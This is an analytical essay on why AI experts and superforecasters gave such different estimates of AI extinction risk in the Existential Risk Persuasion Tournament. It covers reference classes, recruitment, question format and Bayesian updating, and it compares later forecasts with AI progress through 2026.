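The assumption of AGI "by 2070" also lets forecasters imagine different arrival dates. AGI in 2035 would leave 65 years before 2100 in which extinction could happen, while AGI in 2069 would leave 31. If the experts tended to imagine earlier dates, some of the sixfold ratio still reflects disagreement about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later survey that reduces this problem by giving forecasters specific scenarios of AI progress and asking for the chance of a catastrophe in each.

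The 2023 collaboration gives stronger evidence that timing was not the main disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Yet the final median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among concerned participants. However, some sceptics added that an AI would also need physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks might still require people.

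The same project found that the sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to less intelligent species, such as large mammals, when humans arrived. This is the most direct evidence that a choice of class divided the two sides, but it comes from only 22 people, whom the organisers had recruited because they disagreed strongly. People who already thought extinction likely might have found the comparison with mammals more convincing, in which case their forecasts would have determined their choice of class.

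### Worry about other dangers

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who rated AI risk high also tended to rate nuclear and biological risks high. Some of this could arise without bias, because AI could help someone design a virus or make a nuclear war more likely. But *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023), a report on whether faster science is worth the danger of engineered pandemics, gives an example that AI's effect on other risks can hardly explain. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that asteroids, volcanoes or other natural causes would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. A person's views about Ray Kurzweil's predictions or the growth of computing power should not affect their estimate of the chance of an asteroid impact.

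The nuclear forecasts support the same conclusion. A reader's comment on the institute's announcement gives the nuclear specialists' median for extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 as 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI is almost the same, although nuclear weapons have a completely different history, so the gap over AI looks much less unusual. The AI specialists' median for extinction from AI was about five times the nuclear specialists' median for extinction from nuclear weapons, and the superforecasters' medians for the two risks also differed by a factor of about five.

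The two groups also agreed on priorities in the surveys about spending. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in the survey after the tournament, when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any risk.

Clancy concludes that the specialists were probably too pessimistic in general, for two reasons. People who overestimate catastrophic risks are more likely to study them for a living, while it is hard to see why excessive optimists would enter forecasting tournaments and do well. Superforecasters also get regular feedback when they are too optimistic, whereas specialists in rare disasters may never learn that they overestimated a risk.

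The argument about careers is plausible. The argument about feedback is weaker, because superforecasters got their feedback on short-range questions, and someone well calibrated on elections could still underestimate the risk of extinction. Clancy's asteroid figures also group people by how much they worried about AI, not by whether they were specialists. The experts and superforecasters agreed about extinction from natural causes, so any difference in their tendency to worry did not show up on every question.

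Clancy also looked for track records and calls the evidence scant. In a project that Gary Ackerman described in 2014, futurists and biosecurity specialists estimated the chances that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 expected attacks, and their lowest to 1.23. Apparently only one occurred. This is weak evidence that they were too pessimistic, because if attacks were independent and 2.75 was the right average, there would still be about a 24% chance of seeing one or none.

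History could still help explain the gap even if forecasters have a general disposition to give high or low numbers. A forecaster who puts every danger in the class of "past predictions of doom" will give low numbers for AI, viruses and asteroids, while one who thinks of fallen civilisations may give high numbers for all three. The correlation is therefore evidence against explanations that rely only on the history of AI, but much weaker evidence against those that rely on very broad classes.

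### Recruitment

The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to their knowledge of AI. Of the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% reported spending more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. A different set of AI specialists might well have given a lower median forecast.

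These percentages cover experts in every field, and they don't show how much attending meetups changed anyone's forecast. Some people may have gone because they were already worried. Comparing the AI specialists who had attended with those who had not would be a useful check, but the result would be imprecise because there were about 30 specialists in total.

Experts also dropped out at a higher rate than superforecasters. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement put the rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who signed up and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Spending months on forecasts is normal for superforecasters, who already do it as a hobby, but odd for a busy professor. The reader proposed giving all participants a personality test. A simpler test would compare the first forecasts of the experts who left with those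 of the experts who stayed, because if the less worried experts left early, the final median is too high.

Recruitment and reference classes may be parts of the same explanation. Someone who hears about the extinction of large mammals at a meetup may start using it as a guide to AI, while a superforecaster trained for years to start with base rates may be skeptical of predicted events that have none. People's social circles would then influence their choice of class, which would in turn help produce the gap.

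### Earlier estimates and the form of the question

The earlier estimates in the briefing, such as Carlsmith's 5%, may have anchored participants. Most of the estimates Hadshar lists for comparison are between 1.9% and 10%, though their definitions and dates differ. The experts' median of 3% is inside that range, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is well below it.

Both groups had the same briefing. If it pulled everyone towards 5%, it also raised the superforecasters' answers, and the gap would have been wider without it. Anchoring can explain the gap only if the experts paid more attention to the briefing's estimates than the superforecasters did. They may have, since many probably knew and trusted the work of the people who made them, but trusting an estimate because of who made it is more reasonable than anchoring.

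The form of the question could have had a larger effect. The institute showed members of the public known low probabilities for comparison and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. Their median for human extinction from any cause by 2100 fell from 5% to one in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, and their median for AI extinction fell by almost as much.

The ratio between the two answers hardly changed. People put extinction from AI at 40% of the total risk when they answered in percentages and at 50% in the other format. The public therefore seemed to have a fairly stable idea of how AI compared with other dangers, but almost no idea of the absolute level of risk. If the same is true of the experts and superforecasters, another format might lower all their forecasts and leave the eightfold gap in place.

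A change of format could also remove the gap. The reader who raised the issue under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement imagined superforecasters lowering their estimates by three orders of magnitude and experts by four. The superforecasters' 0.38% would then become 0.00038% and the experts' 3% would become 0.0003%, so the two groups would roughly agree. There is no evidence that experts would react more strongly, but if the new format lowered their estimates by a factor ten times as large, it would account for the whole gap without any disagreement about history.

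Readers also disagreed about what caused the drop. One thought that people associate "1 in X" with lotteries and other unlikely events, while another blamed the list of tiny probabilities. The second reader suggested testing these explanations by showing one group rare events as percentages and the other group common events as odds.

### People who predicted others well

If one side was simply unaware of the other's historical comparisons, the forecasts of people who understood both sides should be closer together. The reciprocal scores, which rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts, roughly indicate who those people were. Hadshar reports the median forecasts for the best-scoring fifth of each group.

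| Forecast for 2100 | Best-scoring superforecasters (16 people) | Best-scoring experts (5 people) | Ratio | Ratio for the whole groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 1.82% | 3% | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 0.088% | 0.24% | 2.7 | 7.9 |

The gap is much smaller here, mainly because the best-scoring experts gave far lower forecasts than other experts. Only five experts were in the best-scoring group, so one unusual person could change the expert median substantially.

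The same pattern appears in larger samples. According to Clancy, the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the fifth with the worst scores put it at 7%. Among experts from all the fields, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Both gaps are larger than the sixfold difference between the groups' overall medians, so a participant's reciprocal score was a better guide to their forecast than whether they were an expert.

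Clancy takes this as a reason to trust the lower forecasts, since people who can predict their opponents' answers plausibly understand their arguments best. But the result could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' forecasts. Someone who forecasts 30% and assumes that superforecasters agree misses their median of 0.38% by almost 30 percentage points, while someone who forecasts 0.0001% and assumes the same misses it by less than half a point. If the scores depended on errors in percentage points, they would penalize high forecasters for this habit far more than low ones.

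Hadshar adds that the superforecasters scored better overall only because they were better at predicting each other. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts, which suggests that the superforecasters understood the experts' views fairly well but still disagreed.

### The spread within each group

Individual forecasts differed far more than the medians did. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) converts 163 forecasts of AI extinction by 2100, from the whole tournament, into annual risks. Converted back to risks by 2100, the 5th percentile is about one in a million and the 95th is about 37%. The 95th percentile is therefore roughly 400,000 times the 5th, compared with an eightfold gap between the two medians.

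These percentiles leave out seven participants who gave a probability of exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. A simple count of past human extinctions gives zero, so they may have taken the historical record literally. Grilo thinks they probably meant an extremely small number, which seems more likely. They also had no financial reason to be more precise.

Some of the spread may well come from different reference classes. Forecasts based on extinct mammals and forecasts based on asteroid impacts would differ by a factor of thousands. But participants also disagreed enormously about extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes, where there are millions of years of evidence and much less doubt about which cases to count. For those risks, Grilo's 95th percentile is about 66,000 times the 5th, and nine people answered zero. The two groups' medians matched for natural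 risks, but a good historical record was not enough to make individual forecasts converge.

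## Why did four months of argument change so few forecasts?

Participants spent the summer and autumn of 2022 reading each other's arguments. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the institute's first full account of the tournament, reported that their forecasts barely converged and that they disagreed most about AI.

Participants forecast alone in the first stage. If the later stages changed little, the gap between experts and superforecasters must have been about as large before they began discussing their forecasts. Faults in the discussion can therefore explain why the gap lasted, but not what caused it.

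### How much did the forecasts move?

Individual forecasts were still very far apart at the end. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* reports that nonzero forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in 100 billion to about 92%, and that the median across all participants was about 1%.

The superforecasters disagreed widely even about the near future. Their median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, but one gave 21.9% in the first stage, and at least one gave exactly zero at every stage. The institute reported a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 2.6 percentage points for this question. A few unusual forecasts account for most of that figure. If 87 forecasters had answered zero and one had answered 21.9%, the standard deviation would have been 2.3 points, so we can't tell from it whether typical forecasters moved closer together.

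Medians have the opposite weakness, because they can stay the same while individual forecasts change. If ten superforecasters raise their forecasts past the median and ten others lower theirs past it, the median hardly changes.

Counting people who left early also makes the groups look more stubborn than they were. Dropout rates imply that about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished, or 111 people. The data on AI extinction contain 163 forecasts, so about a third presumably came from people who left before the end. If the 32 AI specialists dropped out at the same rate as other experts, only about 16 finished, but their published median for extinction uses 29 forecasts. Someone who left by August could not respond to an argument a teammate posted in September. A fairer measure would compare the first and last forecasts of the people who stayed, which the public data should allow.

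How much forecasts appear to have changed also depends on the scale. A superforecaster who went from 0.19% to 0.38% would have doubled her forecast, but the change would not be visible on a chart marked in whole percentage points.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, a month after the tournament closed, may have changed few participants' forecasts. The institute reportedly went back to a few of them in May 2023, two months after the release of the more capable GPT-4, and most kept their forecasts. That is weak evidence about all 169 participants, but the 2023 collaboration offers some support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that nine of its 11 sceptics were superforecasters and that the sceptics hardly moved, though the organisers had chosen them as sceptics.

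### Updating from different starting points

Even an ideal debate might not have closed the gap between superforecasters and experts. Suppose a superforecaster at 0.38% and an expert at 3% both learn a fact that is twice as likely to be true if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each should double her odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). The superforecaster's probability then rises to about 0.76% and the expert's to about 5.8%.

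Both forecasters have reasoned correctly and moved in the same direction, but the gap between them has grown from 2.6 to 5.1 percentage points. More evidence of the same strength widens the gap further, until the evidence becomes overwhelming.

| Pieces of evidence, each doubling the odds | Superforecaster | Expert | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.76% | 5.8% | 5.1 |
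| 3 | 3.0% | 19.8% | 16.9 |
| 6 | 19.6% | 66.4% | 46.8 |
| 10 | 79.6% | 96.9% | 17.3 |

In every row, the expert's odds are about eight times the superforecaster's. The superforecaster needs three pieces of evidence to reach the expert's starting forecast. One piece of reassuring evidence that halves the odds brings the two forecasts to 0.19% and 1.5%, which narrows the gap in percentage points but leaves the ratio of the odds unchanged.

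The reference class matters because it sets a forecaster's starting odds. One forecaster may start from the fate of large mammals and another from the record of failed predictions. They can agree about everything they read in four months and still end up with very different forecasts.

In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues describe the stalemate as puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents working carefully through elusive clues. The best-known result behind that intuition is Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two people who start from the same prior and reason by Bayes' rule cannot keep disagreeing once each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Two forecasters who chose different reference classes started from different priors, so they could keep disagreeing without either making a mistake in updating.

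### Should each side have deferred to the other?

Other people's forecasts are also evidence. A superforecaster who thought an expert was as reliable as she was might have settled on the geometric mean of their odds, a probability of about 1.1%. If everyone had done this, the two groups' medians would have met. The medians stayed apart, and each group had some reason to doubt the other's authority.

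The superforecasters could point to experts' poor record of prediction. *Forecasting tournaments* describes an earlier project in which Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on subjects such as wars and economic growth. The specialists were often overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models.

The experts could reply that superforecasters had earned their reputation on other kinds of questions. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a short forum post, argued that everyone should revise their views on AI because superforecasters predict better than specialists. A commenter objected that the main study behind this claim had combined the superforecasters' forecasts with a purpose-built formula but the experts' forecasts through a thinly traded prediction market. The commenter said that amateurs and experts did about equally well when both used prediction markets.

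Another reader pointed out that Samotsvety, the group of skilled forecasters that had also forecast AI test scores, published its own estimates in September 2022, while the tournament was still running. It gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe came first. This is not directly comparable with the superforecasters' median of 0.38% in the tournament, because a takeover need not kill anyone. Still, an expert who knew of Samotsvety's estimate had less reason to treat that median as representative of good forecasters in general.

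### When the class determines what the evidence means

The calculation above assumed that both forecasters agree on how strong the evidence is. They may disagree when the evidence is an AI model doing something impressive.

Suppose the expert thinks there was an 80% chance of seeing such a model by now if AI is on course to be dangerous, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The news then doubles her odds that AI is on course to be dangerous. The superforecaster compares AI with earlier waves of hype, when researchers produced an impressive demonstration every few years and the excitement then faded. She therefore puts the chance of seeing such a model at 80% in either case, so the news gives her no reason to change her forecast. Although both have considered the news, the expert's forecast rises to 5.8%, the superforecaster's stays at 0.38%, and the ratio between them grows from 8 to 15.

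Something like this probably happened in 2022. Google published Minerva's surprising score on the MATH test at the end of June, and the tournament asked for forecasts on the same test. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, a later report by the organiser of the Hypermind contest, tournament participants registered these forecasts in roughly July and October, and at least some of them cited the organiser's blog in the later round. So news of fast progress reached the discussions. Team 344 treated it as a sign that AI was beating expectations, while McCluskey repeatedly met superforecasters who suspected it was the same kind of hype as before.

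Evidence can change how much weight a forecaster gives each reference class. If she gives 90% weight to a class that implies a 0.1% risk and 10% to one that implies 5%, her forecast is the weighted average, 0.59%. Suppose something then happens that had a 20% chance under the first class and a 60% chance under the second. Her weights shift to 75% and 25%, and her forecast more than doubles, to about 1.3%.

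New evidence could help participants choose between the two reference classes only if the classes led to different predictions about something participants could observe. Over four months, those predictions seldom differed. Someone who expected AI to treat people as people treated mammoths didn't expect this to begin by October, so its absence gave them little reason to change their forecast.

Participants mostly exchanged arguments rather than observations, and an argument should change a forecast only if the forecaster hasn't already taken it into account. McCluskey recalled little sign that either group knew much about the subject that he didn't. He suspected that many of the changes people did make were "the blind leading the blind".

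### The organisers' psychological explanation

Karger and colleagues prefer the explanation that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when they were less likely to face embarrassing feedback. A forecaster who is badly wrong about 2024 will find out that year, and her colleagues may too, but hardly anyone who forecast extinction by 2100 will live to learn whether they were right.

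The organisers had expected this problem. In their March 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues described existential risk as a field where feedback on accuracy is slow and has few good substitutes. They intended reciprocal scoring to help, but under it a forecaster could keep an extreme forecast without losing money, as long as she knew it was unusual.

Two findings support the explanation. The strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts only over the long range, and they overestimated other participants' forecasts. Similarly, Tetlock's earlier project found that experts who disliked leaving questions open were especially likely to exaggerate how well they had done on long-range forecasts in their own field.

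The first finding fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. Someone who thinks AI will be harmless until it passes human ability, and very dangerous afterwards, should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, whether or not she is avoiding evidence against her theory.

The second finding is better evidence of a mistake, because what other people forecast is a matter of fact. But believers may have just assumed that others agreed with them, which is a different mistake from looking for evidence that confirmed their views.

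It is also odd to look for extreme forecasts only among worried participants. Someone who puts AI extinction by 2100 at one in 100 billion claims far more certainty than someone who puts it at 30%. If people become careless when feedback is further away, they should also make overconfident forecasts near zero. Those forecasts hardly differ from the superforecasters' median in percentage points, so an analysis on that scale could easily overlook them.

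If people disagree more when feedback is further away, the gap between the medians should be larger for forecasts about later dates. It is larger in percentage points but not as a ratio, so the result of this rough test depends on which measure one thinks describes disagreement better.

Natural causes such as asteroids are a more useful comparison. Forecasts of extinction from these causes by 2100 face the same delay in feedback, yet the two groups' medians agreed, so slow feedback alone can't divide the groups. It may do so only where the historical record is open to dispute, in which case the psychological explanation and the dispute over reference classes would jointly account for the disagreement.

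### What participants remembered

Several participants have given more ordinary reasons. Many of them describe a long exercise on a website that people gradually stopped visiting.

McCluskey thought the first round of persuasion was moderately productive, but that discussion had little left to offer after a couple of weeks. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. The organisers also spread participants' attention over 59 questions, asking them to concentrate on at least 15 assigned ones and encouraging them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to work on a few cruxes, such as when AGI would become dangerous if its goals were wrong, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability.

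Effort had fallen by the time superforecasters and experts met in the same teams, and the people who joined these late discussions half-heartedly were the ones who most needed to hear the other side. One participant pointed out that they had already been working for months by then and the organisers no longer required them to post. Another said the amount of work had worn down their motivation.

Damien Laird, another participant, doubted that written comments were well suited to changing minds. He had often changed his own mind in conversation, but couldn't recall doing so in a thread where people reply hours or days apart. He wanted to set up calls and a live chat to examine people's assumptions. He accepted that these would have been hard to organise and would have made the exchanges harder for researchers to analyse.

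The quality of discussion varied widely. A participant who felt wrongly classed as a superforecaster said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. One member of that group held that an existential catastrophe couldn't happen unless God decided to end the world. Someone else saw forecasters give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. McCluskey wrote elsewhere that Laird had seemed more competent and diligent than most superforecasters in the tournament.

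McCluskey faulted the sceptics' knowledge, while a participant on the other side thought that most of those worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially and hadn't dealt with serious criticism of their arguments. This participant found the website adequate for discussion when people differed by degree, but not for AI, where they disagreed about fundamentals.

Other participants changed their forecasts without being persuaded. A biology expert admitted to having little to contribute on AI and going along with everyone else's predictions. The same expert failed to convince the superforecasters about biological risks, partly because rules against sharing dangerous information prevented the use of the best examples. A participant who put the probability of extinction from AI at 22% suspected that others had treated Toby Ord's published estimate of 10% as the pessimists' position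 and hadn't wanted to seem even crazier by going above it.

The person who blamed falling effort didn't think it was the main cause. They suspected that experts were biased towards high estimates and superforecasters towards low ones, and wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. This seems plausible, because many superforecasters worked in teams with each other in the second stage, before they met the experts, so changing their minds later could have felt disloyal.

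These accounts come from participants who chose to comment afterwards, some of them under a blog post about the results. People with a grievance are more likely to comment than people who enjoyed the tournament. But participants with opposite views of AI made several of the same complaints, so the complaints probably weren't just excuses for not winning.

### The Unjournal's criticisms

The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, released two outside evaluations of the tournament in 2024, the first titled *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the evaluators' suggestions with the later journal article, lists their main concerns. The evaluators asked whether dropouts had biased the results, whether seeing earlier forecasts had anchored participants, and whether the organisers had chosen suitable experts. They also criticised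 the lack of training and the statistical methods.

The evaluators thought that the published confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, which matters most for judging how far people moved. The intervals show how much a group's median might have varied if the institute had recruited slightly different people, not how unsure each forecaster was. Such intervals also usually treat forecasters as independent, but teammates had spent months reading each other's comments. A team of 15 people who copy their most confident member provides much less information than 15 people working alone. A small change in a median between stages could therefore reflect real persuasion, one influential teammate or chance.

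If less worried experts dropped out, that could have kept the expert median up even while discussion was pulling it down. If they left because the worried experts irritated them, the debate did have an effect, but the medians would not show it.

### Telling the explanations apart

If low effort was the main reason forecasts changed so little, people who worked harder should have converged. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the 2023 collaboration counts against this explanation, because its participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, largely understood each other, and still barely moved. One participant, commenting under *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, found its discussions more constructive than the tournament's and thought they had led to more useful updates, so better conversation may have helped a little. But the 2023 participants started unusually far apart, so their failure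 to agree doesn't prove that ordinary experts and superforecasters would also have failed with more effort.

Researchers could check for group loyalty in the existing data. If loyalty made people less willing to change their views, forecasts should have converged within each group during the second stage, then moved little when the groups mixed in the third. If loyalty didn't matter, forecasts should have moved most in the third stage, when many participants first saw the other side's arguments in detail. In that case, teams with an active and well-informed opponent should also have moved more than other teams.

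Confirmation bias and the use of different reference classes are the hardest explanations to tell apart. Under either one, a sceptic would give little weight to an impressive new AI model, and a worried expert would take it seriously. The median forecasts would look the same, and so would most of the rationales, because people protecting a conclusion usually offer a respectable argument for it.

Researchers could tell whether a sceptic's forecast stayed the same because of her reference class or because she resisted the evidence only if they asked her about that evidence before it arrived. A sceptic who sincerely thinks that impressive models are no evidence about extinction should be willing to say so in advance, and to name some other result that would change her forecast. If she agrees beforehand that a certain result would double the odds she gives to extinction, then finds a reason to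 dismiss it when it comes, her reference class does not explain why her forecast stayed the same.

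## Have events since 2022 favoured either side's reading of history?

Most of the tournament's 172 questions are about dates still to come, but the Forecasting Research Institute has scored the first 38, which resolved by mid-2025. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

The institute compared the accuracy of superforecasters, experts answering questions in their own fields, and a sample of the educated public. The most and least accurate groups of tournament participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could easily account for that difference. The public did far worse, at about the third percentile of participants. So neither the superforecasters nor the experts could use this record to argue that the other side should defer to them.

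The institute also compared the forecasts with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either rule. The median forecast of all participants was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Both rules are very crude versions of the outside view, so their success is a point in favour of starting from the historical record. But the institute notes that many of the questions suited these rules, because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

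### AI and climate technology

AI was the great exception to slow change. The institute reports how much probability each group had given to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
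| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more on every question. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad result was 2035, ten years too late. The best score on MATH had already jumped to 50.3% during the tournament, and a Metaculus question by Barnett (2021) resolved with a best score of 94.8% before 2025, so the no-change rule would have done very badly on that benchmark.

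If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have given a probability of about 0.003% that all four would happen, and the experts' about 0.2%, some 65 times as high. But the same advances in language models lay behind all four, so the evidence for the experts' view is much weaker than that ratio implies. If the four results count as a single event, the averages suggest that it was about 2.5 times as likely on the experts' view of AI progress as on the superforecasters', which is a real but modest advantage for the experts.

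The difference between a 2.3% and an 8.6% forecast of the Olympiad result hardly shows in a score that covers 38 questions. Both forecasts did very badly on that question and would score 0.95 and 0.84 respectively on the Brier scale, where 1 is the worst possible score.

On climate technology, the experts made the opposite error and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

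The superforecasters expected less progress than the specialists did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts further off for AI but closer for hydrogen and carbon capture. Team 340 had advised skepticism about experts' forecasts because AI experts were so optimistic. Applied generally to specialists' forecasts about their own technology, that advice would have worked for climate and failed for AI. Two fields are too few for a base rate, but they show that it isn't safe to assume experts exaggerate progress.

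### What is left of the record of failed predictions?

In 2022 several teams expected AGI to come late because earlier predictions of its arrival had been wrong. Since then, forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly.

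The clearest cases are in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known answers, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His prediction was more optimistic than most, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

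Todd has argued since early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has an interest in this conclusion, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he includes his own failed forecasts, such as giving a breakthrough of that kind only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Whether this damages the reference class depends on which predictions belong in it. If it contains only predictions that AGI will exist by a certain year, its record is as bad as before, because none of the dates that have passed brought general agreement that AGI exists. If it also includes predictions about what AI will be able to do by a certain year, many of those have turned out too cautious. The 2022 teams switched fairly freely between these two kinds of prediction. For example, Team 337 relayed a complaint that Metaculus had been too optimistic about technology, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario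 Analysis* reports that the Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated in Steinhardt's comparison of forecasts of AI test scores. The paid forecasters on Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin.

The comparison with earlier waves of hype has held up less well. McCluskey reported that many superforecasters suspected recent AI was "the same kind of hype". If it had been, progress should have faded within a few years. It had not by late 2026, so on this point the sceptical reading of history did worse than the other, which had predicted a different outcome.

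Todd also offers a rough measure of delay, which the teams' lists of failures lacked. Anyone who expected company leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well, so the promises came true but took up to three times as long. If the same factor applied to a 2022 forecast that AGI would arrive in 2040, the 18 years would become 54 and the date would be 2076. That delay would matter a lot for forecasts of what happens by 2050, but it would still leave 24 years before 2100. However, there is no strong reason to think that a rule for promises about the next few months holds for decades.

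Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. A sceptic can fairly say that the world has changed slowly even though AI's test scores have changed quickly. However, AI companies' sales have grown quickly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

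### When do forecasters now expect AGI?

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a new group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since 2025. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers answers from April and May 2026, reports a median date for AGI of 2047 among the panel's superforecasters and 2050 among its experts.

To count as AGI under the question's definition, an AI system must be on general sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The question counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

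Both dates assume that this happens before 2100, and each group gave that an 80% chance. The assumption makes the dates earlier than they would otherwise be. Without it, the experts' 50% chance by 2050 becomes 40% (0.8 × 50%), and their 75% chance by 2065 becomes 60%. The year by which they thought AGI more likely than not would therefore fall between the two, at about 2057.

In the tournament the order was reversed, with superforecasters giving a median of 2060 for a system passing four tests and AI specialists giving 2046. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives another 2022 baseline that is later still. It put the superforecasters' forecasts into researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when the computing power to train transformative AI would become available, and the median result was about 2090. Cotra's own figure had been 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022.

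The surveys asked about different milestones and polled different people. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that only 63 of the 277 experts who had answered were computer scientists, while 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. Such a panel might well give later dates than the tournament's AI specialists, even if nobody had changed their mind. The superforecasters' answers are harder to explain this way. In the survey after the tournament, they gave a stronger form of AGI a 13% chance by 2070, while the new panel's answers imply about 40% by 2047.

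Better evidence that people changed their minds comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who predicted in the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, how important AI would be by 2040. They used a scale of past technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them.

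Superforecasters and experts now make this choice between historical comparisons in almost the same way. In 2025 the superforecasters' most common choice was the level of credit cards. By 2026 it was the level of electricity, as it was for the experts. Superforecasters also gave an 8.5% chance that AI would matter as much as the rise of humans, close to the experts' 11%. The comparison with extinct mammals is also based on the rise of humans, but a forecaster can think AI will change the world that much without thinking it will drive humans extinct.

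### Why faster progress says less about extinction

Progress in AI helps forecasters estimate when a dangerous system could exist, but a mathematical proof produced by an AI is little help in estimating what such a system would do. In the survey after the tournament, even when superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median probability of human extinction from AI was half what the AI specialists had given without that assumption.

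Humanity's survival since 2022 doesn't favour the superforecasters either, because both groups' median forecast of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030 was below 0.1%.

A small study supports the distinction between speed and harm. In a pilot survey with the institute, METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. METR measured progress in "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms using it. An acceleration meant that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

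The specialists' median forecast gave this a 20% chance, and the superforecasters' gave it 8%. METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI was beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians rose to 20.5% for the specialists and 18% for the superforecasters, so most of their disagreement about speed disappeared once they assumed the same thing about AI's abilities.

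When METR asked about extreme events, however, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a doubling of the world's energy use in one year, the specialists gave every event a median probability above 18%, and the superforecasters gave every one less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar factors when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so the ratio between them changed little. If both had tripled their forecasts, for instance, a superforecaster at 0.4% would have moved to 1.2% and a specialist at 20% would have moved to 60%.

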